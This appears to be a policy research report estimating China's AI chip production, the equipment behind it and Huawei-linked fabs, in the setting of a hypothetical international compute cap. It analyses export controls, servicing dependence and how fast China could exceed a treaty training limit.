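JP Morgan's forecast of 300,000 to 350,000 large dies for Cambricon in 2026 allows a rough check of the 1.1 million figure. If each were as fast as one of the 910C's dies, they would provide up to about 140,000 H100-equivalents, leaving at least 80,000 for everyone else. The real speeds differ, and some dies will fail in packaging, but 1.1 million seems a reasonable order of magnitude.

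Adding together the most optimistic forecasts for each company would be a mistake, because the companies draw on the same SMIC wafers and CXMT memory. Extra chips from Cambricon could mean fewer from Huawei. Epoch AI allows for growing competition by lowering Huawei's assumed share of CXMT's HBM from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

### The gap with Nvidia

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. That would be about four times as many chips as Huawei makes, each almost seven times as fast on paper, for a gap of about 26 to 1 in total computing power. Huawei's output would reach only 6% of Nvidia's even at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. McGuire uses different production figures and gets a similar result for 2026, under 3% in the median case and 4–5% in the aggressive one.

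The performance gap between individual Nvidia and Huawei chips is growing. Both analyses expect Nvidia's best accelerator to be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. Huawei's Ascend 970 should come close to the performance of Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 arrived.

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's chips would provide nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei's in 2026, by Epoch AI's median estimate, and about 100 times as much in 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 its advantage falls to 11 times in memory but rises to 9 times in computing power per gigabyte. As the supply of Chinese HBM grows, the gap in computing power would therefore narrow less than the gap in memory.

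In this domestic case, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. But the estimate leaves out chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR. If Huawei made 750,000 960PRs in 2028, with the same arithmetic speed as the 960DT but no HBM, they would add 760,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia, but China's own supply would be about three quarters larger.

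Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, which it treats as a rough scenario, is 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. It assumes that Chinese companies start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, a chip with no published specifications, and that the 980 is twice as fast as the 970. Each 980 would then equal about four H100s, so the total would require 3 to 4.5 million chips. Even this optimistic total would be only 12–18% of the computing power that Nvidia might ship in 2028.

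These percentages don't compare China with the United States, because Nvidia sells chips worldwide, including to countries that might stay neutral after a compute cap collapsed, and American companies such as Google also design their own accelerators. A military or economic planner would need to know where the chips are, which Nvidia's production figures don't show.

### How much performance survives in use

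McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, although it is rated at 79%. If all of Huawei's chips fell short of their ratings by the same proportion, its 2026 output would be equivalent to about 670,000 H100s rather than 880,000. This estimate is rough because one ratio can't describe every task and the 950 has a different design.

Huawei's new Atlas 950 SuperPoD uses 8,192 of the company's 950DT chips and fills 160 cabinets. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches connects eight groups. Each chip can send about one terabyte per second into the network, though congestion on shared links may slow data going to distant chips.

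Nvidia guarantees each chip in its Blackwell rack 0.9 terabytes a second to the other 71, but the speed drops to 0.1 terabytes a second outside the rack. Huawei's network could therefore be faster for work spread over thousands of chips, unless congestion cancels the advantage. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to tell, such as how fast data can move from one half of the system to the other.

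One promising use is running *mixture-of-experts* models, which consist of many specialised parts and use only a few of them for each token. Spreading the parts over a large system gives the model more memory. The chips exchange many very small messages, so the capacity of each link matters less. The benefit depends on software that keeps most traffic between nearby chips.

Huawei's own projections suggest a smaller gain in training. Xu said an Atlas 950 would train models 17 times as fast as the earlier system of 384 910Cs. The Atlas 950 has 21 times as many chips, so each 950DT would contribute about 80% as much as a 910C. For generating text, where the 950DT can use four-bit numbers, Xu projected a 26.5-fold gain, or about 24% more per chip. He made these projections a year before the system was due.

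The 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill only 39 such systems, even if Huawei used every chip for them.

Software may make a larger difference than the network. On one Nvidia system, SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Huawei announced in 2025 that it would improve its CANN platform by publishing the source code of the platform's basic operations and other core Ascend software. The 950 supports the programming model that Nvidia's CUDA relies on, which should make existing code easier to adapt. Chinese developers who are short of chips have a strong reason to find and fix the remaining problems.

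DeepSeek's choices are the best evidence that training on Ascends is still difficult. The company tried and failed to train R2 on them. It has since ordered the 950DT in large numbers but has no plans to use it for training, TechNode reports. Huawei designed the 950DT partly for training, and DeepSeek has repeatedly called the shortage of computing power its biggest constraint. DeepSeek may need the chips more urgently to serve its users, but if it trusted Ascends for training, it would have good reason to keep that option open.

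Large models can be trained on Ascend chips. Huawei announced in 2025 that it had used 8,192 of them to train Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Other developers might not be able to do the same, because Huawei's engineers knew the hardware better than any customer could, but the result shows that poor software would not reliably keep China below a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

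Electricity is a smaller obstacle. Chips made on older processes use more power for the same work, and Nvidia claims that its new Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. If each Ascend needed 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, 1.5 million of them would need about 2.3 gigawatts. DeepSeek's site in Inner Mongolia alone will be on the scale of a gigawatt. McGuire considers China at least equal to the United States in electricity generation, so China can probably supply the extra power.

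### How much computing power China has

Annual estimates put Huawei's Ascend output for 2024 through 2026 at roughly 1.6 million H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 sales in 2024, mostly of the 910B, which come to about 200,000 H100-equivalents. The estimates for 2025 and 2026 are 560,000 and 880,000 H100-equivalents. If other Chinese designers supplied a fifth of national output throughout, China's total would be about 2 million. Some of those chips will have failed or gone abroad, and the total excludes China's Nvidia chips.

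Huawei's output for 2026 alone is equivalent in computing power to about three times xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest data centre that McGuire identified at the end of 2025. Colossus had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. However, China's chips are scattered among many owners, and a single training run can use only chips connected by a sufficiently fast network.

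A single Atlas 950 is therefore a more realistic unit for judging what China could do in a breakout. At 30% of its rated speed, it would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in less than five days. If DeepSeek linked its planned 160,000 chips and used them for training at the same efficiency, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in 24 days. Huawei would make that many chips in less than two months at its estimated 2026 rate.

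## Chipmaking equipment bought before the controls

Huawei can keep up that rate only while the machines in Chinese fabs keep running, and foreign companies built most of the important ones. Five companies hold 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking tools: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. Chinese fabs bought heavily from all five while the export controls still had gaps.

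### What China bought

The fullest public record of these purchases is *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee obtained sales data from all five companies. Chip plants in China paid them $38 billion in 2024, 66% more than the roughly $23 billion they paid in 2022. China's share of the companies' revenue rose from 25% to 39%. The totals include servicing, and some of the money probably came from foreign-owned plants in China, but state-owned Chinese enterprises accounted for 69% of the 2024 sales.

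China supplied 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue that year and 36% of both ASML's and Applied Materials', according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). The House committee's figures imply a share of about 42% for Lam Research.

American rules mostly shifted sensitive sales from American toolmakers to foreign ones. In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies already on a US restricted list, 56% less than in 2022. ASML sold such companies $2.98 billion and Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion, together more than three times as much as in 2022. Part of that increase came from Washington adding more companies to its lists.

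The rush was most extreme in lithography. The committee gives China's share of the machines that ASML sold, by number:

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

SMIC relies on immersion machines to make its 7nm-class chips. These machines hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted sales of ASML's three best immersion models to China. Orders for two of them fell to zero, but between 2023 and 2024 Chinese fabs nearly tripled their orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, which can also make 7nm-class chips, though less efficiently.

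The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) calculates that about 90 of the 129 immersion machines ASML shipped in 2024 went to China, for $5–7 billion. It blames the slow pace of the Dutch controls, which weren't widened until September 2024. That gave Chinese buyers about two years to stock up after the first American rules.

Sales have since slowed. China provided 33% of ASML's sales in 2025 and will provide around 20% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*.

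### In use, in storage and still on sale

Counts of China's lithography machines depend heavily on what they include. In 2023 the head of ASML's Chinese business said the country had about 1,400 of the company's lithography and measuring machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023). Far fewer are useful for AI chips. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, relays a count of 343 immersion machines and a claim that 270 ASML machines can make 7nm processors. If the count of 343 is right, China bought about a quarter of its immersion machines in 2024.

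Most of these stockpiled machines are probably in use. *Lithography War*, by @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, puts the number in operation at about 350. It gives no separate figure for machines in crates, but the number in operation is so close to the total stockpiled that there can't be many.

Other tools may well be in storage. A commentary on SemiWiki, an industry site, argued that China's 2023 buying spree went beyond what it needed for current or even near-future production. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes how a buyer can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab, restricted or not. The key tools that SMIC bought ahead of their supporting equipment may be among those in storage.

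Nobody outside China has published a count of stored tools, and American officials would struggle to make one. They need Chinese permission for each visit, which can take weeks or months to arrange, and security personnel escort them, according to a congressional letter quoted in the House Select Committee on the CCP's 2026 report.

China can also still buy more equipment. TrendForce notes that only the most advanced immersion machines are off limits to the whole country. The restrictions on older ones apply to particular companies. The committee's 2026 report gives the example of Huali, a Hua Hong group company that is preparing a 7nm line in Shanghai. When the report came out, Huali's fab was not on the Entity List, the main US blacklist, and US allies had not restricted it either. A fab may already have all its tools by the time governments agree that it is advanced.

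ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026. If China received a fifth of them, in line with its share of ASML's sales, that would add about 26 to its fleet. The number could be higher, since China's share of immersion machines in 2024 was almost twice its share of ASML's revenue.

### Why a machine is not yet capacity

The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the 90 machines bought in 2024 could support several million 7nm-class wafers. It starts from a speed of at least 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million exposures a year for a machine that never stops. A 7nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab without EUV must repeat about a dozen of them two to four times. That comes to roughly 92 to 116 exposures per wafer:

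- 90 machines × 2.4 million = 216 million exposures a year
- 216 million ÷ 92 to 116 = 1.9 to 2.3 million wafers a year
- 1.9 to 2.3 million ÷ 12 = about 155,000 to 195,000 wafers a month

The total would be higher if cheaper dry machines printed the coarse layers. Even without them, one year's purchases could in theory support about eight times as many advanced wafers as Nikkei's sources say China makes. The number of lithography machines therefore can't be what limits its output.

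Much of the difference arises because memory makers and fabs that produce 28nm chips also use immersion lithography machines, and because every machine has some downtime. The rest comes from the other things a fab needs to produce good wafers.

Engineers first have to assemble and align the lithography machine, which weighs around 50 tons. Then they match it to the others on the line. Every machine distorts the image slightly, and different machines may print successive layers of the same chip, so the fab measures those distortions and corrects for them. The fab then runs test wafers and adjusts exposure, etching and deposition together until enough dies work. The slowest group of tools limits the whole line's output, so another lithography machine doesn't increase output if wafers are already queuing for inspection.

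A working line also uses up supplies, many of them foreign. Chinese companies hold less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive resist used in immersion lithography, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Resist spoils, so a fab can't store enough for several years. The light sources in ASML's machines come from Cymer in California and have parts that wear out. Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany is ASML's only lens supplier, and ASML has told investors that it would effectively have to stop business if Zeiss could not deliver for a long period.

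Fabs also depend on the toolmakers' own engineers. @lithos_graphein writes that ASML's machines generate a stream of operating data that the fabs can't see. A Chinese fab that owns a machine can still lack the information it needs to diagnose a fault.

### How long the lines would run without foreign servicing

Two sources suggest that a cut-off would quickly harm Chinese fabs. The American Enterprise Institute says that immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often carries out on site. Patel and colleagues considered a rule requiring a US licence to sell restricted fabs any tool with American content, or to service it there, wherever the tool was made. They predicted that existing Chinese fabs would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". SMIC's earlier trouble with breakdowns, when suppliers were merely reluctant to help,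 also suggests that the harm would come quickly.

But Chinese fabs have already survived a partial cut-off. American rules bar US citizens and companies from servicing tools in advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, and SMIC still introduced its N+2 process in 2023 and N+3 in 2025. This is an imperfect test, because ASML may still provide basic maintenance, though not major upgrades, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. The US government also approved many licences. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024, of which the Commerce Department approved 110 and denied 22. Most were probably for older types of equipment.

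The work of independent engineers is better evidence of what China could do alone. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Chinese fabs had upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand components and help from outside specialists, and were using them to sustain 7nm production. Engineers who can upgrade a machine can probably do much of its routine maintenance. ASML also has a repair centre in Beijing, and its Chinese staff and any parts in stock would presumably stay in the country after a cut-off. Second-hand parts from abroad would be a less secure supply.

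China could also strip some machines for parts to keep others running. By the arithmetic above, a fab that starts 20,000 advanced wafers a month needs at most 2.3 million exposures a month. A machine running at half its theoretical speed makes 100,000 exposures a month, so 23 machines would be enough, and 70 could handle 60,000 wafers a month. With 270 suitable machines, China could lose almost three quarters of them and still handle 60,000 wafers a month.

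That calculation counts machine hours but ignores accuracy. The finest layers need the machines that align most accurately, and SMIC may have few of those. The spare machines also belong to other fabs. Taking them from CXMT would worsen the memory shortage, and taking them from 28nm fabs would cut off chips for cars and appliances. A government that considered AI chips vital might accept losing the car and appliance chips.

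Production seems more likely to decline gradually than to stop suddenly. Lines making AI logic chips could plausibly run for a year or more, with falling yields and more interruptions, if China found enough photoresist. A country that planned its breakout could also stock up on spare parts beforehand.

The argument for worry depends on Chinese chipmaking being beyond the reach of foreign governments. This is largely true for the first six to eight months, because the accelerators finished in that period would come from wafers already in the fab. After that, foreign governments could probably reduce output, though none of this evidence shows that they could halt it.

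### Dependence by type of tool

In 2023, Chinese toolmakers supplied 3.2% of the world market and 14% of their home market, up from 6% in 2020. Their share of the home market varied widely by type of tool.

*Lithography* is where China depends most on foreign suppliers. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls it the most stubborn bottleneck. The established Chinese supplier, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), makes mainly i-line machines, which use a longer wavelength than DUV machines and print older chips. Even in i-line machines, SMEE had won only 4% of the market, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

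*Inspection and measurement* probably come next. KLA specialises in these tools, and the House Select Committee on the CCP lists inspection among the categories where China still relies heavily on the United States and its allies. Multi-patterning increases the need for them because a fab has to measure a misplacement of a few nanometres before it can correct it. A line would keep running with poor measurement, but the fab would find out too late that it was printing defective dies.

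*Deposition and etch* tools add thin films to the wafer and cut patterns into them. China has strong companies in this field. War on the Rocks reports that AMEC, based in Shanghai, can make some etching tools for 5nm chips and has sold equipment to TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron. China's share of the world market for dry etching tools rose by eight percentage points in five years, according to the Georgetown researchers. Naura, Piotech and AMEC helped raise its share of the deposition market from 2% to 7%.

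Chinese toolmakers still can't make some of the tools in this group. Patel and colleagues thought AMEC could replace foreign machines for relatively mature jobs such as etching insulating layers or copper, but that only Lam and Tokyo Electron could make the very cold etching tools that advanced flash memory needs. AI logic chips don't need those tools, but a fab that has spent years perfecting a process on a Lam etcher can't switch to a Chinese one without retuning the process.

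*Ion implanters* fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Two American companies, Applied Materials and Axcelis, make most of these machines. Implanters don't have to draw fine patterns, so they should be easier to replace than lithography machines.

*Bonding* tools, which join dies in packages and memory stacks, matter more for HBM than for logic. China is making progress in advanced packaging tools, but its memory makers still want Austrian and Dutch machines for the most precise stacking.

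SiCarrier, a state-owned group, aims to cover almost the whole list. Its subsidiaries work on lithography, optics, etching and chemicals, and one of them raised $2.8 billion by selling a quarter of its shares. By comparison, Applied Materials had raised $700 million in new capital since 2022, though it can also invest its large profits.

### China's own lithography machines

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion machines. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, founded in August 2023 with about $1 billion in registered capital. It seems to have absorbed engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, SiCarrier's lithography subsidiary. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source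 says* (2026) reported that the company planned to deliver its first machines to major Chinese chipmakers during 2026.

The reported plan is to produce about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, which is low for "mass production". Together they would equal 7% of the immersion machines China already has.

The quality of Chinese-made lithography machines is unknown. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* notes that nobody has shown one in public or published its speed or overlay, the error in aligning one layer with another. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm. The gaps between the finest wires in SMIC's N+3 process are about 10 nm wide, so a Chinese machine with twice ASML's overlay error might print good 28nm chips but be useless for the critical layers of an Ascend chip.

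Since September 2025, SMIC has been testing a domestic immersion lithography machine that Yuliangsheng developed under the codename Mount Everest. Sources told the Financial Times that it could print 7nm-class chips through multi-patterning, and in theory 5nm chips at much lower yields. Chiu (2026) judged in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that the Chinese machines were still not ready for production a year later.

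Chinese machines could still be useful without printing the hardest layers. SMIC could use them for the easier exposures and reserve its ASML machines for the difficult ones. Even 25 mediocre machines could help a production line that was losing foreign ones to breakdowns.

The EUV project is at a much earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) points out that, even if the claim is true, the machine would not be commercially viable until 2030 at the earliest. As of August 2026, the prototype had not made any chips. Epoch AI expects China to succeed in building advanced lithography machines only after 2030, which would limit SMIC to roughly 5nm-class density until then.

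A breakout before 2030 would therefore depend on the ASML machines that China already owns. A cap that lasted into the 2030s would give Chinese toolmakers time to build replacements.

### What new American rules would do

The main proposal in Congress is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would extend the controls on key tools, including all immersion machines, from particular companies to all of China. The US government would first ask its allies to adopt the same rules within 150 days, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). After that, Washington could act alone by claiming authority over foreign machines that contain American parts or technology.

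The bill also covers tools already in China. On 23 November, @lithos_graphein reported that it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, which would cut off servicing for immersion machines. Negotiators had still not settled the text two days later, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk.

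Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also voiced serious concerns, as reported in People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The outlet belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has an interest in publicising the dispute.

Supporters of tighter rules argue that controls on chipmaking tools keep Chinese output low. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times as much capacity for advanced AI logic as China in 2025, after adjusting for quality. It recommends banning all sales of immersion lithography machines to China.

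ASML replies that a ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking and so defeat its own purpose. The mechanism is plausible, because a Chinese fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its yields on an unproven machine, and a toolmaker without customers can't learn from use in production. The engineer @lithos_graphein gives the example of Nikon, saying that its immersion machines are as good as ASML's but that it still can't get them into advanced fabs.

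China planned to make its own chipmaking equipment before the controls began, however. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* says the *Made in China 2025* plan called for domestic immersion lithography machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Since 2014 the state has committed about $100 billion to the chip industry through its main investment fund, and the House Select Committee on the CCP doubts that toolmakers could absorb much more money. On that view, a ban can't make replacing foreign tools a higher priority than it already is. But a ban could still help Chinese toolmakers in a way that funding hasn't, by leaving fabs with no alternative to their machines.

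Having foreign machines also helps China copy them. Patel and colleagues describe fabs that install a Chinese tool beside a Western one, run the same experiments on both, and use the Western tool's readings to calibrate the Chinese one. Chiu argues that foreign servicing speeds up this work and that the United States could restrict that servicing under existing rules. @lithos_graphein fears that ending ASML's servicing would instead help China copy the machines, because Aishengna could take over the maintenance of some 350 of them, dismantle them freely and collect the operating data that ASML now keeps to itself.

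The disagreement is about whether Chinese engineers would learn more from machines that ASML maintains or from ones it no longer supports. No country has lost ASML's support for a whole fleet of immersion machines, so no precedent settles the question. The effects of new sales are easier to judge. China already has hundreds of machines to study, so its engineers would learn little from another 26, but the additional machines would increase production capacity and leave fewer orders for Aishengna.

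For a compute cap, the timing of a servicing cut-off matters as much as its severity. If the United States and the Netherlands ended servicing now, output would probably fall over the next few years, but China would learn to maintain the machines itself, and the threat of a cut-off would be useless by the time a cap collapsed. If ASML kept servicing the machines during the cap, allied governments could withdraw its engineers on the day of a breakout. This would disrupt fabs that still depended on them, but too late to affect chip production in the first few months.

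## Huawei-linked fabs and the question of hidden capacity

US controls on chipmaking tools mostly apply to named companies, and Huawei appears to rely on several fabs that don't carry its name. In August 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a Washington trade group, warned that Huawei was building a secret network of fabs across China to get around the sanctions. The SIA said Huawei had acquired at least two existing plants, was building three others and was receiving an estimated $30 billion from the Chinese government (Business Recorder, *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns*, 2023, citing Bloomberg).

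The network was less secret than the warning implied. The SIA told Bloomberg that several media outlets had reported the same developments months earlier, according to Fox Business' *Huawei building secret chip network to dodge US sanctions*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* lists the five plants' products as older logic chips, commodity memory, image sensors, microcontrollers and power chips, so the plants didn't look like sources of AI chips.

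By May 2025 the Financial Times had obtained satellite images of three plants in Guanlan, a part of Shenzhen near Huawei's headquarters, where construction began in 2022. Its investigation, summarised in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025), found that Huawei was leading the development of all three. One would make 7nm phone processors and Ascend AI chips, while the toolmaker SiCarrier and the memory company SwaySure ran the other two.

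Tsai and Li, in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, relayed South Korean reports, based on unnamed people in the industry, that Huawei controlled seven chip companies with 11 fabs and that at least five of the fabs could use processes finer than 7nm. The second claim is hard to believe because one of the companies named makes DRAM, another specialises in chips for household and industrial devices, and SMIC, with far more experience, was still making 7nm-class chips. The total of 11 fabs also conflicts with Tsai and Li's own breakdown, which assigns nine production fabs to three of the companies and three more to SwaySure, making 12 before the other three companies are counted.

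### The companies

The table covers those seven companies and SiCarrier. The last column rates the evidence that each company is linked to Huawei. This evidence is often stronger than the evidence for what a plant makes.

| Company | Main products | Owner on paper | Link to Huawei | US Entity List | Evidence of link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiCarrier | Chipmaking tools | Shenzhen state fund | Grew out of a Huawei laboratory | Since December 2024 | Strong |
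| SwaySure | DRAM | Shenzhen state fund | Supplies memory for Huawei's cars and consumer devices | Since December 2024 | Good |
| Pengxinwei (PXW) | Logic | Shenzhen state fund | A former Huawei executive runs it | Since December 2022, tightened in 2024 | Good |
| Pengxinxu (also Pensun or PST) | Logic, including phone chips | Shenzhen state fund | Reported investment by Huawei | Since December 2024 | Good |
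| Si'En, Qingdao | Microcontrollers and power chips | Qingdao's state-asset agency | US government finding | Since December 2024 | Fair |
| Fujian Jinhua (JHICC) | DRAM | Local state investors | The SIA's warning and industry sources | Since 2018, tightened in 2024 | Fair |
| Pengjin | Power chips | Shenzhen state fund | Builds opposite PXW | Not among the December 2024 additions | Fair |
| DGGMT, Dongguan | Phone chips | Dongguan's state-asset agency | Unnamed industry sources | Not among the December 2024 additions | Weak |

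The best public evidence comes from the US Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) gives "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as an alias of SiCarrier. It lists SiCarrier, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Si'En for the same reason, a significant risk that they would contribute to Huawei's efforts to help China make advanced chips. The addresses also suggest ties between the companies, since SwaySure and Pengxinxu share three floors of one Shenzhen office building, and PXW and SiCarrier have premises in the same industrial park.

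This evidence has limits. The legal test requires only a risk of contributing, which is easier to show than control, and the department did not publish the facts behind its decision. The four companies with overlapping addresses could also share offices because the same Shenzhen fund holds all of them.

The listings have different effects. Suppliers need a licence even to sell certain tools made abroad with American technology to SwaySure, Pengxinxu, Si'En and PXW. But officials review applications to sell less sensitive tools to SwaySure and Pengxinxu case by case, so these two companies could still get some equipment legally.

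Sources disagree most about PXW, the company that could matter most for AI logic. Tom's Hardware described it in 2023 as a maker of image sensors and radio chips. Patel and colleagues called it an advanced logic producer in 2024, and the Financial Times listed it among makers of older logic in 2025. The company may have changed its plans, or its public description may never have matched them. An estimate of the breakout reserve based on company descriptions could therefore be too high or too low.

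### State owners and Huawei's staff

Most of these companies belong to local governments. Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, a city fund, owns PXW, Pengxinxu, SwaySure and Pengjin outright, according to Tsai and Li. EqualOcean reports that SwaySure started in March 2022 with 5 billion yuan ($745 million) of capital, all controlled by Shenzhen's state-asset system.

The company register names the Shenzhen fund as SiCarrier's sole owner and doesn't mention Huawei. *China's Chip cities* (Stokols, 2026) describes a division of labour in which Huawei provides technical direction and demand while state investors hold the facilities. SemiAnalysis, however, believes that Huawei owns and operates the fabs dedicated to its chips and staffs them with its own employees. One insider in the Korean reports said that even factory workers talk of Huawei running the plants. eeNews Europe's *Huawei reportedly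 building secret fab network* identifies PXW's head as a former Huawei executive.

State ownership alone is poor evidence of concealment. Stokols points out that Chinese cities routinely provide the land and money for chip plants and set up funds to hold them. Hefei did this for CXMT, which has no need to hide its owners. Huawei has also denied the reports, telling the Financial Times that it had no plans for its own plants, according to The Standard's *China aims to triple AI chip output reducing Nvidias dependency FT says*. That denial could be literally true if Shenzhen owns the buildings and Huawei supplies the engineers.

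Separate companies have a clear advantage under US rules because registering a new company takes less time than a US government investigation of it. Patel and colleagues describe how Pengjin, which was not on the Entity List in October 2024, was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, which was listed. Pengjin could import nearly all the Western tools needed for 7nm chips. Pengxinxu, also unlisted at the time, had a new fab next to SMIC. The Commerce Department listed Pengxinxu five weeks after the article appeared but did not add Pengjin.

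Patel and colleagues estimated that the whole network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would have made it the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking tools. The estimate is uncertain because its stated growth of 27% over 2023 implies about $13 billion for the two years together, but a year later SemiAnalysis put Huawei's purchases at just over $9 billion. Either sum would buy far more equipment than a shell company would need to look like a real chipmaker, though some of the equipment went to SiCarrier's engineers to take apart and copy.

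### SMIC's wafer bridge

US rules also treated two connected SMIC fabs as separate facilities. Patel and colleagues published a satellite image of the enclosed bridge that joins them. An automated overhead track in the bridge can carry wafers between the buildings, so they work as one continuous cleanroom for production. One fab was on the Entity List and worked on advanced logic for AI chips, while the other could import tools because it declared that it ran only older processes.

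A wafer could therefore cross the bridge for a step on a machine that SMIC could not legally have installed in the first building, then return. Patel and colleagues think SMIC obviously does this. But the image shows only that it could, and large chipmakers often connect neighbouring fabs for ordinary reasons, such as sharing spare machines.

In December 2024 the Commerce Department acted on a similar suspicion when it listed a SMIC research company in Shanghai and an innovation centre in Beijing, because both had acquired or tried to acquire American tools that could support advanced production at listed fabs. The research company shares a street address with the SMIC subsidiary that was already on the list.

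Patel and colleagues conclude that regulators should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable, because nobody outside the country can control how a tool is used once it is there. That seems right for a breakout reserve too. If the compute cap collapsed, no rule would stop wafers from crossing the bridge between fabs, so an analyst should count every suitable machine on a site, whatever its owner has declared.

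### Whether the new plants can match SMIC

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that a fab dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year and that two more would follow in 2026. Once fully running, the three could together produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did in 2025, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025). SemiAnalysis later cited reporting that the plants could exceed SMIC's total output. The Financial Times' narrower claim is more plausible because SMIC also makes a very large number of older-generation chips.

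To match SMIC's 7nm-class lines, the new plants would have needed a capacity somewhere between under 20,000 wafers a month, according to Nikkei's sources, and the 45,000 that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to reach by the end of 2025. At the lower figure and the yields used earlier, they could supply logic for up to 400,000 working Ascend 950s a month after packaging losses.

There is little sign that Huawei's own fabs are making chips in high volume. SemiAnalysis wrote in September 2025 that SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips, and in February 2026 Nikkei's sources put the whole country's output below 20,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis had expected Huawei's fabs to free capacity at SMIC for other designers. Instead, fifteen designers were competing for that capacity in July, and Huawei said in September that it could not make enough chips. Demand has also grown, so the new fabs could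 be running without having relieved the shortage, but output on SMIC's scale should have been noticeable.

The delay isn't surprising, since the May 2025 investigation found that Huawei's Guanlan line was at least a year from full operation because it would depend heavily on untested Chinese tools. Reporters disagreed about who ran which building. Tsai and Li cite sources who thought the supposed Huawei logic plant was probably SwaySure's, in which case it would make memory. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* notes that chipmakers and toolmakers normally work together on production lines, though not as closely as in Guanlan.

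In December 2026, the Huawei-linked logic plants are most likely making some 7nm-class wafers, or preparing to, at well below SMIC's volume. If so, they belong to the slower part of the reserve, since their buildings and tools could add output over a year or two. More logic would help little while HBM is scarce, because most of the extra dies would have to be stored or used in 950PRs.

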